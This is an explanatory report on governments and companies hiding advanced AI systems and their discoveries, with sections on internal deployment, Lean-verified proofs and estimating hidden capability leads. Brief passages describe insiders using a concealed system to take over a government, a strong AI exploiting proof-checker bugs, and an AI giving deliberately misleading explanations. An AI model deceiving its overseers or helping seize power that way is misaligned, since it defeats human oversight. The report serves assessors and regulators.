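# Covert use of advanced AI by governments and companies for scientific and strategic advantage

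## What counts as covert use of advanced AI

A government or company uses advanced AI covertly when it deliberately hides the system's existence, abilities, purpose or results from people who are affected by them or have a right to know about them. The most serious worry is that a government or company will build a system that can make discoveries people could not, tell nobody, and use the discoveries to gain profit or military strength.

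A few companies build the most capable AI systems. By late 2026, two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), had announced mathematical results from systems that the public could not use. Outsiders could read the results but could not examine the systems that produced them. A company or government using AI covertly might hide the results too.

### Four things an actor can hide

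An actor can hide that an AI system exists, or acknowledge the system but hide its capabilities. It can also be open about both but hide what it uses the system for. It can also hide what the system has found, such as a new material or a flaw in widely used software.

Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators have no reliable way to find out the first three for themselves: which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do and how the company uses them. That list leaves out findings, which matter a great deal when the suspicion concerns scientific or strategic gain, because an owner can delete a model and keep a formula it produced.

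The four occur in different combinations in these three invented cases. In the first, a company announces a model, publishes its test scores and sells access, but does not mention that its own traders use the model to buy and sell shares. In the second, a ministry uses a model for weapons research in a laboratory that appears in no public budget. In the third, a company announces a model, describes what it can do, says it considers the model too dangerous to release, and gives only a few outside testers access.

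| Invented case | Existence | Abilities | Purpose | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a trading desk | Public | Public | Hidden | Hidden |
| Ministry with an unacknowledged laboratory | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Company withholding a model for safety | Public | Public in outline | Public | Public, or reported to a regulator |

The trading company and the ministry are both using AI covertly, though neither is necessarily breaking the law. Many states permit secret weapons research, and "covert" means that the use is concealed, whether or not it is legal.

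The third company has a withheld model, which the public knows about but few or no outsiders can use. This is not covert, because outsiders know enough to ask questions, press for access and prepare for similar systems elsewhere. For example, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its staff heavily used Claude Mythos Preview for coding and generating data, and that certain customers had access but the general public did not. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* put the number of outside partners at roughly 50.

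The third company's conduct would become covert use if it used the model for a purpose it had not stated, such as the trading in the first case, understated the model's abilities to a regulator or its own board, or quietly exploited a software flaw the model had found. Giving a false reason for withholding the model is a different fault. Big Technology asked whether the company might be citing danger to hide a shortage of the computing hardware needed to serve the public. If so, the company would have misled people about its motive and perhaps exaggerated the model's abilities, which is the opposite of hiding a lead. A withheld model and a covertly used one can look identical from outside, so a stated reason proves little until someone compares it with records of use.

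The word "deliberately" is one of two parts of the definition that are hard to apply in practice. A developer that does not know what its model can do is not deliberately hiding it, and developers do sometimes lack this knowledge. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in its models' abilities, including those of an internal model that it had disclosed but did not plan to release.

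The other is who has a right to know, and when. The evaluation group METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that merely possessing a powerful model puts the public at risk, because thieves may steal it or staff may misuse it. On that view nearly everyone is affected, but METR also accepts that disclosure need not be immediate and that secrecy gives some protection against theft. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a workable compromise in which the public gets summaries while regulators and trusted third parties get the sensitive detail through secure channels. A company that does this honestly is keeping some details confidential, but its use of AI is not covert.

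### Models, compute and internal deployment

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by having it process large amounts of data and adjusting the weights to improve its output. In later stages of training, the model attempts tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for completing them. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a question or do a piece of work. Training and running a model both require compute, which means computing work and hardware, and specialists measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general ability reached at the time, so a model can stop being a frontier model within months even if it hasn't changed.

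Training an advanced AI model costs far more than using it to answer a single query. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an estimate of $40 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, against a few cents for each query afterwards. Using AI to make a discovery can cost far more than a query. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that a non-public system had helped solve part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million award. That effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems, according to figures from The Guardian cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. A hidden research programme on that scale would need a lot of hardware even after training had ended.

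Internal deployment is the use of a system only inside the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when engineers are still building the system and it does no useful work yet. Charnock and colleagues instead define the term by task, and include models that are also on sale if the developer uses them for work such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining its core infrastructure. The trading company falls outside both definitions, since its model is on sale and trading is not one of the listed tasks. Covert use and internal deployment overlap, but an inspector who looks only at unreleased models will miss covert use of models that are on sale.

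Developers have several reasons to use their strongest systems themselves first. One is testing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes weeks or months of evaluation and adjustment before a possible release, and notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Another reason is that internal versions can be more useful than the ones on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that staff may work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models read the company's private code or start new training runs.

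Competition also gives companies a reason to keep a system in-house. Stix and colleagues stress that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a system that could do their work might be worth more inside the company than on the market. Selling it would also give rivals the same help. Stix and colleagues also mention Safe Superintelligence, which has announced a single product, a safe system beyond human intelligence. If it sticks to that plan, it will presumably keep every earlier system it builds internal.

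### How progress could move out of sight

*AI Behind Closed Doors* remains the fullest statement of why this matters. Stix and colleagues say that for a decade anyone could follow AI progress through public releases and make rough forecasts from it. That visibility depends on companies continuing to release their best work. If a company instead used its best model to improve the next one, and repeated this with each new model, abilities could rise quickly while outsiders learned little about it from the products on sale.

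Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a calculation about algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a given result requires as methods improve. Efficiency after *t* years is *E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × *k*^*t*, where *E*₀ is the starting level and *k* is the yearly factor of improvement. An earlier estimate puts *k* at about 3. If AI researchers raise it to 9, a normal year's progress takes half a year, because 9^*t* = 3 when *t* = 0.5. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but moving from 3 to 9 only doubles the speed. Research that ran three times as fast would raise *k* to 27 and make a normal year's progress in four months. In either version, the speed-up is assumed rather than measured, and is meant to give a feel for the scale.

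If the gains come from better software on chips the company already owns, no new data centre goes up to alert outsiders, and power could concentrate undetected. The company could put a huge AI workforce into any industry it chose, and might acquire intelligence analysis capabilities or cyberweapons that normally belong to states. Regulators and labour movements would react too slowly to act as a counterweight. In the most extreme scenario, Stix and colleagues imagine a handful of insiders using such a system to seize control of a government.

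A company's ability to hide its AI progress depends heavily on whether software improvements alone can sustain it. If better methods require ever larger experiments, the company will need more chips, and acquiring them leaves traces. Even on fixed hardware, it would have to divert compute from customers to its own research, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how they divide compute between the two.

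The argument also depends on internal use being worth more than sales. This is unproven, and these companies still earn their money by selling access. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about ending public release of future frontier models and keeping them for internal use. Stix and colleagues expected rivalry to push companies to do this, while the staff who spoke to Mills cited safety. The effect on outside visibility would be much the same. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

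Secrets also leak. In March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, a faulty setting in its publishing software exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The company then confirmed that it was testing a new model. This is some comfort, but less than it seems, because the known cases don't include secrets that never leaked.

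### Governments and companies

Companies mostly keep secrets to make money or stay ahead of competitors. Governments more often have military or diplomatic reasons, since an adversary that learns of a new capability can copy it or prepare a defence.

Governments and companies differ more sharply in how the law helps them keep AI use secret. A government can classify a project, which makes disclosure a crime and limits the right to know to some ministers, legislators and inspectors, and perhaps treaty partners. A company has trade secrecy and its employees' non-disclosure agreements. These work well against competitors but much less well against a regulator that can demand documents, although the AI laws of 2025 leave gaps for systems that a company never releases.

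The leading companies start ahead on resources because they have the frontier models and the people who know how to train them. A government has public money, secret data and the power to compel, but it may find it easier to obtain a frontier model from a company than to build one. Stix and colleagues note that companies might merge with state projects or come under partial state control, and they list government partners among the groups that could get early access to an internal system. A mixed case, in which the state uses a company's unreleased model and protects it with state secrecy, therefore seems more plausible than a ministry developing its own model alone.

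### What is documented and what is conjecture

It is well documented that developers use their strongest models privately before release, sometimes for months, and that the public may not know these models exist. Unreleased models have also been documented contributing to major discoveries. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with an internal version of Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, and two organisations from the community around Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day. No human yet fully understands it. The case is evidence of what an unreleased system can do, but not of concealment,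 because Alpöge published the proof and named the tool.

The evidence for the size of the gap between internal and public systems is weaker. More than two dozen people told Mills anonymously that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the released ones, but outsiders cannot check the comparison. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, say only that internal systems may be significantly ahead, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

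The rest is conjecture. No publicly documented case shows a company or government using AI to make discoveries beyond human reach and secretly profiting from them. There is also no public evidence that a state laboratory is ahead of the leading companies, or that a self-improving system is running unnoticed. Mills reports that internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found little evidence about internal practice. A well-kept secret would also leave no public evidence, so the lack of a known case should lower suspicion only a little.

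### The order of an assessor's questions

Suspicion usually starts with something odd, such as a patent that nobody can explain or a firm whose trading profits seem too high. An assessor should first determine whether people could have achieved the result with ordinary tools, because if they could, most of the case disappears. The assessor should then estimate how far ahead of public systems the suspected one could be, since that affects the value of its discoveries and how long the advantage would last before someone else caught up.

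Searching is expensive and can do harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it makes sense to know the stakes before looking for chips, buildings, or telltale changes in who works where and who has stopped publishing. The findings will indicate whether the matter belongs with a company's regulator or with the bodies that oversee secret government work. An assessor chooses the response last, probably with some of the earlier questions still unanswered.

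## Judging whether a discovery is beyond human capacity

An assessor who comes across a surprising result needs to find out whether people could have produced it, whether they can check it, and whether they can understand it. A superhuman discovery does not necessarily fail all three tests, because a result can fail one and pass the others.

A computer can find the prime factors of a 250-digit number, which nobody could do by hand. Yet the answer is easy to understand, and anyone can check it by multiplying the factors together. By contrast, in 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze had a proof he had produced himself, but according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm it. He asked specialists in checking proofs by computer for help, and half a year later they found that it was correct.

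The production test matters most when the suspicion concerns a hidden system, and it is easy to get wrong. By late 2026 anyone can pay to use AI models, so the test has to include what a good team could do with them. People might find almost anything eventually, so the test should also be limited to what they could have done with the time and money the suspected owner had.

### Could people have proved the Riemann hypothesis?

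Levent Alpöge's proof, made with an unreleased version of Claude, is a good case to practise on because much about it is public. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers and equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these zeros are easy to find, at the negative even numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single line in the complex plane. If he was right, the count of primes up to any size stays as close to its expected value as possible.

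Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks, from the start of serious work on 6 October to the breakthrough on 15 November, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A month earlier, Terence Tao, perhaps the most respected living mathematician, had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

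However, Tao's guess already allowed for help from AI. He misjudged how fast AI would improve, which is little evidence of what people could have done alone. The 167 years without a proof are better evidence, but they overstate how much effort people made. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that many experts hardly worked on the problem directly because they saw no clear path.

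Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, spent almost twelve years writing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and his draft of about 900 pages became public on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. In press coverage quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible and without major gaps. Masullo said it was not ready to submit. If the proof holds up, people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's contribution was to do it roughly a hundred times faster.

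*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which divides the credit between him and Claude. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the matching setting for the full problem. Claude then made dozens of advances that, he says, astonished him. One was a way to imitate Stepanov's method, an older argument that proves a related statement about curves by using polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, and Claude suggested using a chain of constructions called theta lifts, with a length of √*X* for a sum over primes up to *X*.

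This is one employee's recollection of working with his employer's product, published the day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing. But a log of the prompts and replies would be much better evidence of who had which idea, and an assessor with the power to demand one should.

The novelty of the ideas also matters, because people could more easily have reached a result made of familiar parts. On 6 October OpenAI had announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not put together. Alpöge's proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

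### How a small program can check what nobody can read

Alpöge released code rather than a conventional paper: 17,374,215 lines in Lean, a proof-checking language, spread over 175,187 files. A reader who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need more than sixteen years to read it all.

Nobody has to, because of formal verification, which means checking by computer that each step of a proof follows from stated axioms. In Lean a small program called the kernel does the checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It works like this:

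1. Someone writes the statement to be proved in Lean, using definitions that people have already agreed on.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof. They can use any method they like, including programs that search for steps automatically, because Lean turns the outcome into a long series of elementary inferences.
3. The kernel takes the inferences one at a time. Suppose that earlier files prove *A* and also prove that *A* implies *B*. When a later file claims *B*, the kernel looks up both results, confirms that the *A* in one matches the *A* in the other, and accepts *B*. It needs no information about what *A* means or why anyone wanted *B*.
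4. If an inference breaks a rule, the kernel rejects it, and nothing that depends on it counts as proved.
5. If every inference passes, the final statement follows from the axioms. Someone then lists the axioms, to make sure that the author didn't slip in an extra one, such as the Riemann hypothesis itself.

A longer proof gives the kernel more steps to check, but the steps are no harder. The independent kernel nanoda checked Alpöge's proof in less than half an hour. People only have to read the statement, which can be very short even when the proof is enormous.

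Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that having one program check another's work isn't circular here, because Claude is statistical and fuzzy while Lean's checker follows fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written several versions of the checker in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

In July 2026, however, Lean's developers fixed two bugs, either of which would have let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, true or false. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs was safe from that bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), but not from the other, according to its *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). nanoda did not have this other bug, but Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof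 could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

An honest author is very unlikely to hit such a fault by accident, but an author who wants to deceive might look for one, and a strong AI could be good at finding it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends different checks for honest and possibly malicious proofs. An assessor dealing with a secretive organisation should treat its proofs as possibly malicious.

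Lean's *Comparator* is the recommended tool for that case. The assessor writes a file that contains the theorem but no proof, and the other party supplies the same theorem with a proof. Comparator processes both files in a sealed-off part of the computer. It confirms that every definition used in the statement is identical in the two files, which prevents anyone from redefining the zeta function as something easier. It then checks the list of axioms and runs the proof through the kernel. The guarantee fails if the assessor has already opened the other party's files on the same machine, because opening them could have altered the assessor's copy of the theorem.

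Checking a proof with several kernels adds protection. Developers can test their kernels on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite with 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97, while some newer kernels accept a few.

### What the certification establishes

The Lean and Mathlib communities issued the certification of 21 November. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), a non-profit that develops the Lean language, endorsed it. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct."

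People had to judge the statement by reading it. It says that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported a formal version for Mathlib the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it for the occasion. Having someone else write the target in advance removes the easiest way to cheat.

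Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, lists what volunteers had checked by the morning of 22 November. The whole archive compiled, the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and five kernels had accepted the proof. The volunteers had also combined the proof with existing work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the sums of divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This usefully tested whether the formal statement had the consequences it should have.

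The communities certified the proof while some of the slowest checks, including part of the Comparator run, were still going. No check had rejected it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, and ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that these passed Comparator and several independent kernels. It would be unreasonable to doubt the result now.

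The certification covers less than some headlines suggest. Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to further functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, that proof compiles but relies on three extra axioms taken from published theorems, and someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems. So far, the kernel has verified only that the extension holds if the three axioms are true.

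A kernel also cannot check whether an answer is useful. Lean's documentation for Comparator gives an example in which a solver must find a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". The solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof valid but worthless. The documentation therefore tells users to have such answers checked separately, perhaps by a person.

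### The missing explanation

The Riemann proof passes the checking test, but at the end of 2026 it had not passed the test of understanding. International Business Times reported in December that no journal had published a complete account that people could read. Alpöge admitted in his announcement that he had not mastered large parts of the mathematics. Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state.

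The gap has narrowed quickly. Sernau's versions contain about 300,000 and 76,000 lines, and at ten seconds a line, the shorter one would take just over five working weeks to read. According to Root.cz, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the central argument in 15 steps. Its main idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot themselves be very large, which eventually forces the exponent 1/2. Rubinstein's draft is 265 pages long and leaves several intermediate results without a readable proof, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The rh-lean-roadmap project has published a 1,687-page account, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of this material, and by the end of November nobody independent had reviewed either of the two longer accounts in full.

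A claim that nobody understands a discovery should include a date, because it may stop being true. Mathematicians could follow an outline within ten days, and some may understand the whole argument within a year or two. If an assessor treats a lack of understanding as proof of superhuman origin, that evidence could disappear before the report is finished.

### Results that a proof checker cannot settle

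OpenAI's results of 6 October are harder to assess as a group. The company released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, or 706 significant results by the count in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Many came with Lean proofs, and an assessor can treat those much like the Riemann proof. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Experts will have to read these, and Spektrum notes that some fields have fewer than a dozen researchers. An AI can therefore produce mathematics faster than people can check it, even when each manuscript is readable.

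In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, a set of proteins that carry out chemical reactions in a cell. A group in Copenhagen disputes the credit. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, people had already done at least part of the work, and the discovery is weak evidence of anything beyond human reach. Here too, a record of what the model received and when would be the deciding evidence.

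No one yet knows what the enzyme system does, and finding out will take experiments. Someone has to make the proteins, mix them with the substances they might act on, and compare the results with those from a version with the enzyme disabled. Another laboratory should then repeat the experiment. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof because everything needed to judge it is in the proof. Lean could also confirm that a prediction follows from a model of the enzyme, but the model might still be wrong.

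This matters to someone looking for covert use. An organisation could check a secret theorem on its own computers with free software, but checking a secret drug, material or weapon would take far longer and require laboratories, supplies and staff.

### What a secret owner loses

Anthropic would have lost fairly little by keeping its work secret in the Riemann case. Outside volunteers ran the checks quickly and gave everyone else a reason to trust the results, but Anthropic could have run the same software itself. Anthropic's own staff also shortened the proof. ITHome reports that an outside project could find only about 8 per cent of the code to remove and never got the trimmed version to compile.

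Secrecy would do much more harm where no checker exists. Scientists outside an organisation have their own equipment and assumptions, and often a motive to prove a rival wrong. People inside a secret project share the same data and superiors, and may want the result to be true. If they cannot follow the AI's reasoning, they may have little besides its own explanation to judge the result by.

An AI's explanation of a discovery can be wrong even when the discovery works. Suppose a defence ministry's AI designs an alloy and attributes its strength to the arrangement of its crystals. The samples pass every test, but their strength comes from an impurity in one supplier's metal. When the ministry changes supplier and builds a thousand engines, the parts crack. Outside metallurgists who tried to reproduce the alloy with their own metal would probably have discovered the problem early. An explanation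 could also be deliberately misleading, if the system or someone controlling it had a reason to steer the ministry's decisions.

A false description of the Riemann proof briefly went unchallenged. Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers and mathematicians repeated the figure. Readers had no easy way to tell that it was false, because the proof really was too long to read. The checks were unaffected, and Alpöge corrected the figure within three days because the public was asking about it. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. A false statement like this might last much longer inside a secret programme.

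### Are there explanations that people could never grasp?

Philosophers disagree about whether any discovery could be permanently beyond human understanding. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that none could be, because people are "universal explainers". A general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks people can similarly understand any explanation. In his view, if an alien or a machine understands something that we do not, the difference must lie in speed or memory, and we can make up for both with time and tools. He considers the claim that some explanations are closed to us in principle much like a belief in the supernatural.

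Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so McGinn sees no reason to think the series ends with us. His example is how the brain produces consciousness, which may have a natural explanation that requires concepts people cannot form.

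Both positions are relevant to the test of understanding, and also to the test of production, since people cannot devise a theory if they cannot form its concepts. Neither position rules out checking a discovery. Someone who does not understand a theory could still confirm its predictions, and a proof assistant's kernel can check a formal proof whatever its subject.

Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity is more relevant to the checking test. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every part of it that matters for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. The original 17 million lines were opaque to everyone in the ordinary sense. It is doubtful that they were essentially opaque, because people can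 read any one of the lines, and the later versions were short enough for a patient person to read in full. Formal verification lets people trust a result despite this opacity, provided they have good reason to trust the kernel.

The mathematician William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) explains why many mathematicians would not be satisfied with that. He thought the point of mathematics was to increase human understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston believed the dispute that followed arose because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. His argument concerns the test of understanding, and it fits the reaction to Alpöge's proof well. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was thrilled that someone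 had solved the problem but found the way it was solved "slightly unsatisfying".

The Riemann case fits Deutsch's view better than McGinn's. The proof uses concepts that people invented, such as theta functions and elliptic curves, and the main obstacle was its length, which tools soon reduced. However, the case cannot refute McGinn's view, because one success does not show that humans can understand every explanation. A discovery beyond human understanding might also look, for years, just like one that nobody had yet simplified.

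An assessor should take a result seriously once it has passed a proper check, even if no one can yet explain it or say whether it is beyond human capacity. A trading firm can profit from a pattern that none of its staff can explain, and an army can use a material without knowing why it is strong.

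## Measuring how far hidden systems are ahead of public ones

An actor's hidden lead is the gap between the best system it has and the best system others know it has. Assessors should express it in months of progress where they can. A two-month lead means the hidden system is about as good as the one outsiders would expect the actor to have in two months.

A hidden lead does not necessarily put its owner ahead of everyone else. A laboratory in third place might secretly build a model that only matches the best one on sale. The laboratory would have a hidden lead, perhaps of several months, but its discoveries would be no harder for others to make, because anyone could buy the same abilities. The assessor must therefore also compare the hidden system with the best publicly available one.

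Outsiders cannot test hidden systems, so they must rely on what companies disclose and what leaks. The best information so far concerns one company, Anthropic, in the summer of 2026.

### Release delays

The simplest clue to a company's hidden lead is how long it usually keeps a model before releasing it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one two months later. For two months out of every three, it has a model that is three months of progress ahead of anything it has released. Then it releases that model and has nothing better for a month. Its average lead is two months, the same as the delay, but on any given day the lead is either three months or zero. An assessor therefore needs to know both the company's usual delay and when it last finished a model.

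Real delays vary a lot. The delay was at least six weeks for Mythos Preview and six months for GPT-4. The figures also depend on whether the count starts at the end of training or at the first internal use, which can be weeks apart.

A public release may not close the gap completely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, the public caught up with Anthropic's vetted customers in most fields, but not in biology or cybersecurity.

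A list of past delays also leaves out every model that a company never released, and those may be the ones that matter most.

### Model 2 and the August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, an assessment of the dangers of its models as of 15 July. In it the company disclosed two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to models that outsiders already knew about. Model 2 was better than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had announced by the report's cut-off date.

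Anthropic staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, produce training data and run longer tasks with little supervision. The company had no plans to release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the model a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use." The improvement was smaller than the one Mythos Preview had brought earlier in the year.

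Model 2 gave Anthropic a hidden lead until the report came out, after which the model was known but still withheld. The disclosure makes it possible to roughly measure a lead that had been hidden a day earlier.

Accounts differ on why Anthropic held Model 2 back. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reports that the company considered it too powerful to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the model might be highly specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up its competitors. An assessor should try to find out which account is right, because a routine experiment is less likely to be far ahead of public systems than a model withheld for being too powerful.

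According to Xataka, Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not plan to release the model. Outsiders therefore know less about unreleased models, which are the ones they most need to measure. A company could run the full set on its internal models too, and a regulator could reasonably ask it to.

### Turning a score into weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rises by about 14 to 15 points a year. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) gives AECI scores of 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2, a gap of 1.5 points. If the two scales matched, the lead would be:

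1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.100 years, or just over five weeks

1.5 ÷ 14 = 0.107 years, or about five and a half weeks

凤凰网 credits the scores to a social media user called prinz. thezvi, who worked through the report independently, gives the same gap of 1.5 points and calls it about a month of progress. This supports the size of the gap, but not the individual scores.

Anthropic reworded its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview to distinguish the company's "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard. A fork is a copy that its owner changes separately, so a point on one scale may well differ from a point on the other.

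Past AECI scores offer a rough check. Mythos Preview scored 158.91 and Mythos 5 scored 2.38 points more, and Anthropic announced them about two months apart, in April and June. That is roughly 14 points a year, close to Epoch's rate. But this trend rests on only two models, and their announcement dates may not reflect when Anthropic finished them. The scores also have large margins of error because few tests are still hard enough to separate the strongest models, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. The true gap could be close to zero or several times larger.

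Anthropic's public statements give another way to estimate the lead. In June Anthropic called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained". On 1 September it described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its "latest and most capable" model. If both statements were literally true, Model 2 became the company's best model after the June statement and lost that position by 1 September, so it led for less than three months. The September statement is weaker evidence, since Anthropic may have meant only models it had released.

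Anthropic published the report a month after the date it covers. By then, much of the five- or six-week lead could have disappeared, or a better model could have replaced Model 2.

### Why a small average can hide a large gap

Any single number can understate how far ahead a hidden model is in one field. Suppose an index is a simple average of scores in ten fields, and a hidden model scores 15 points higher than the public one in chemistry and the same in the other nine. Its average is only 1.5 points higher, which looks like five weeks of progress, but in chemistry it is about a year ahead. Epoch's index combines tests in a more complicated way, but it has the same limitation.

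Something similar seems to have happened with Model 2. 凤凰网 reports that it was stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others. It did especially well on CoBench, which tests models on Anthropic's real research and development tasks. The table combines figures from 凤凰网 and thezvi.

| | AECI score | CoBench success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
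| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's own researchers | – | 85% |

Mythos 5 was 34.7 percentage points behind the human researchers on CoBench. Model 2 closed more than a third of that gap, 12.5 points, while its AECI score barely changed. Nobody can convert that gain into months because there is no steady trend to compare it with; the previous model had done worse than its predecessor. thezvi guesses that the AECI understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not bother to give it a wide range of general skills. If so, the AECI averages Model 2's results mostly over tasks it was not built for.

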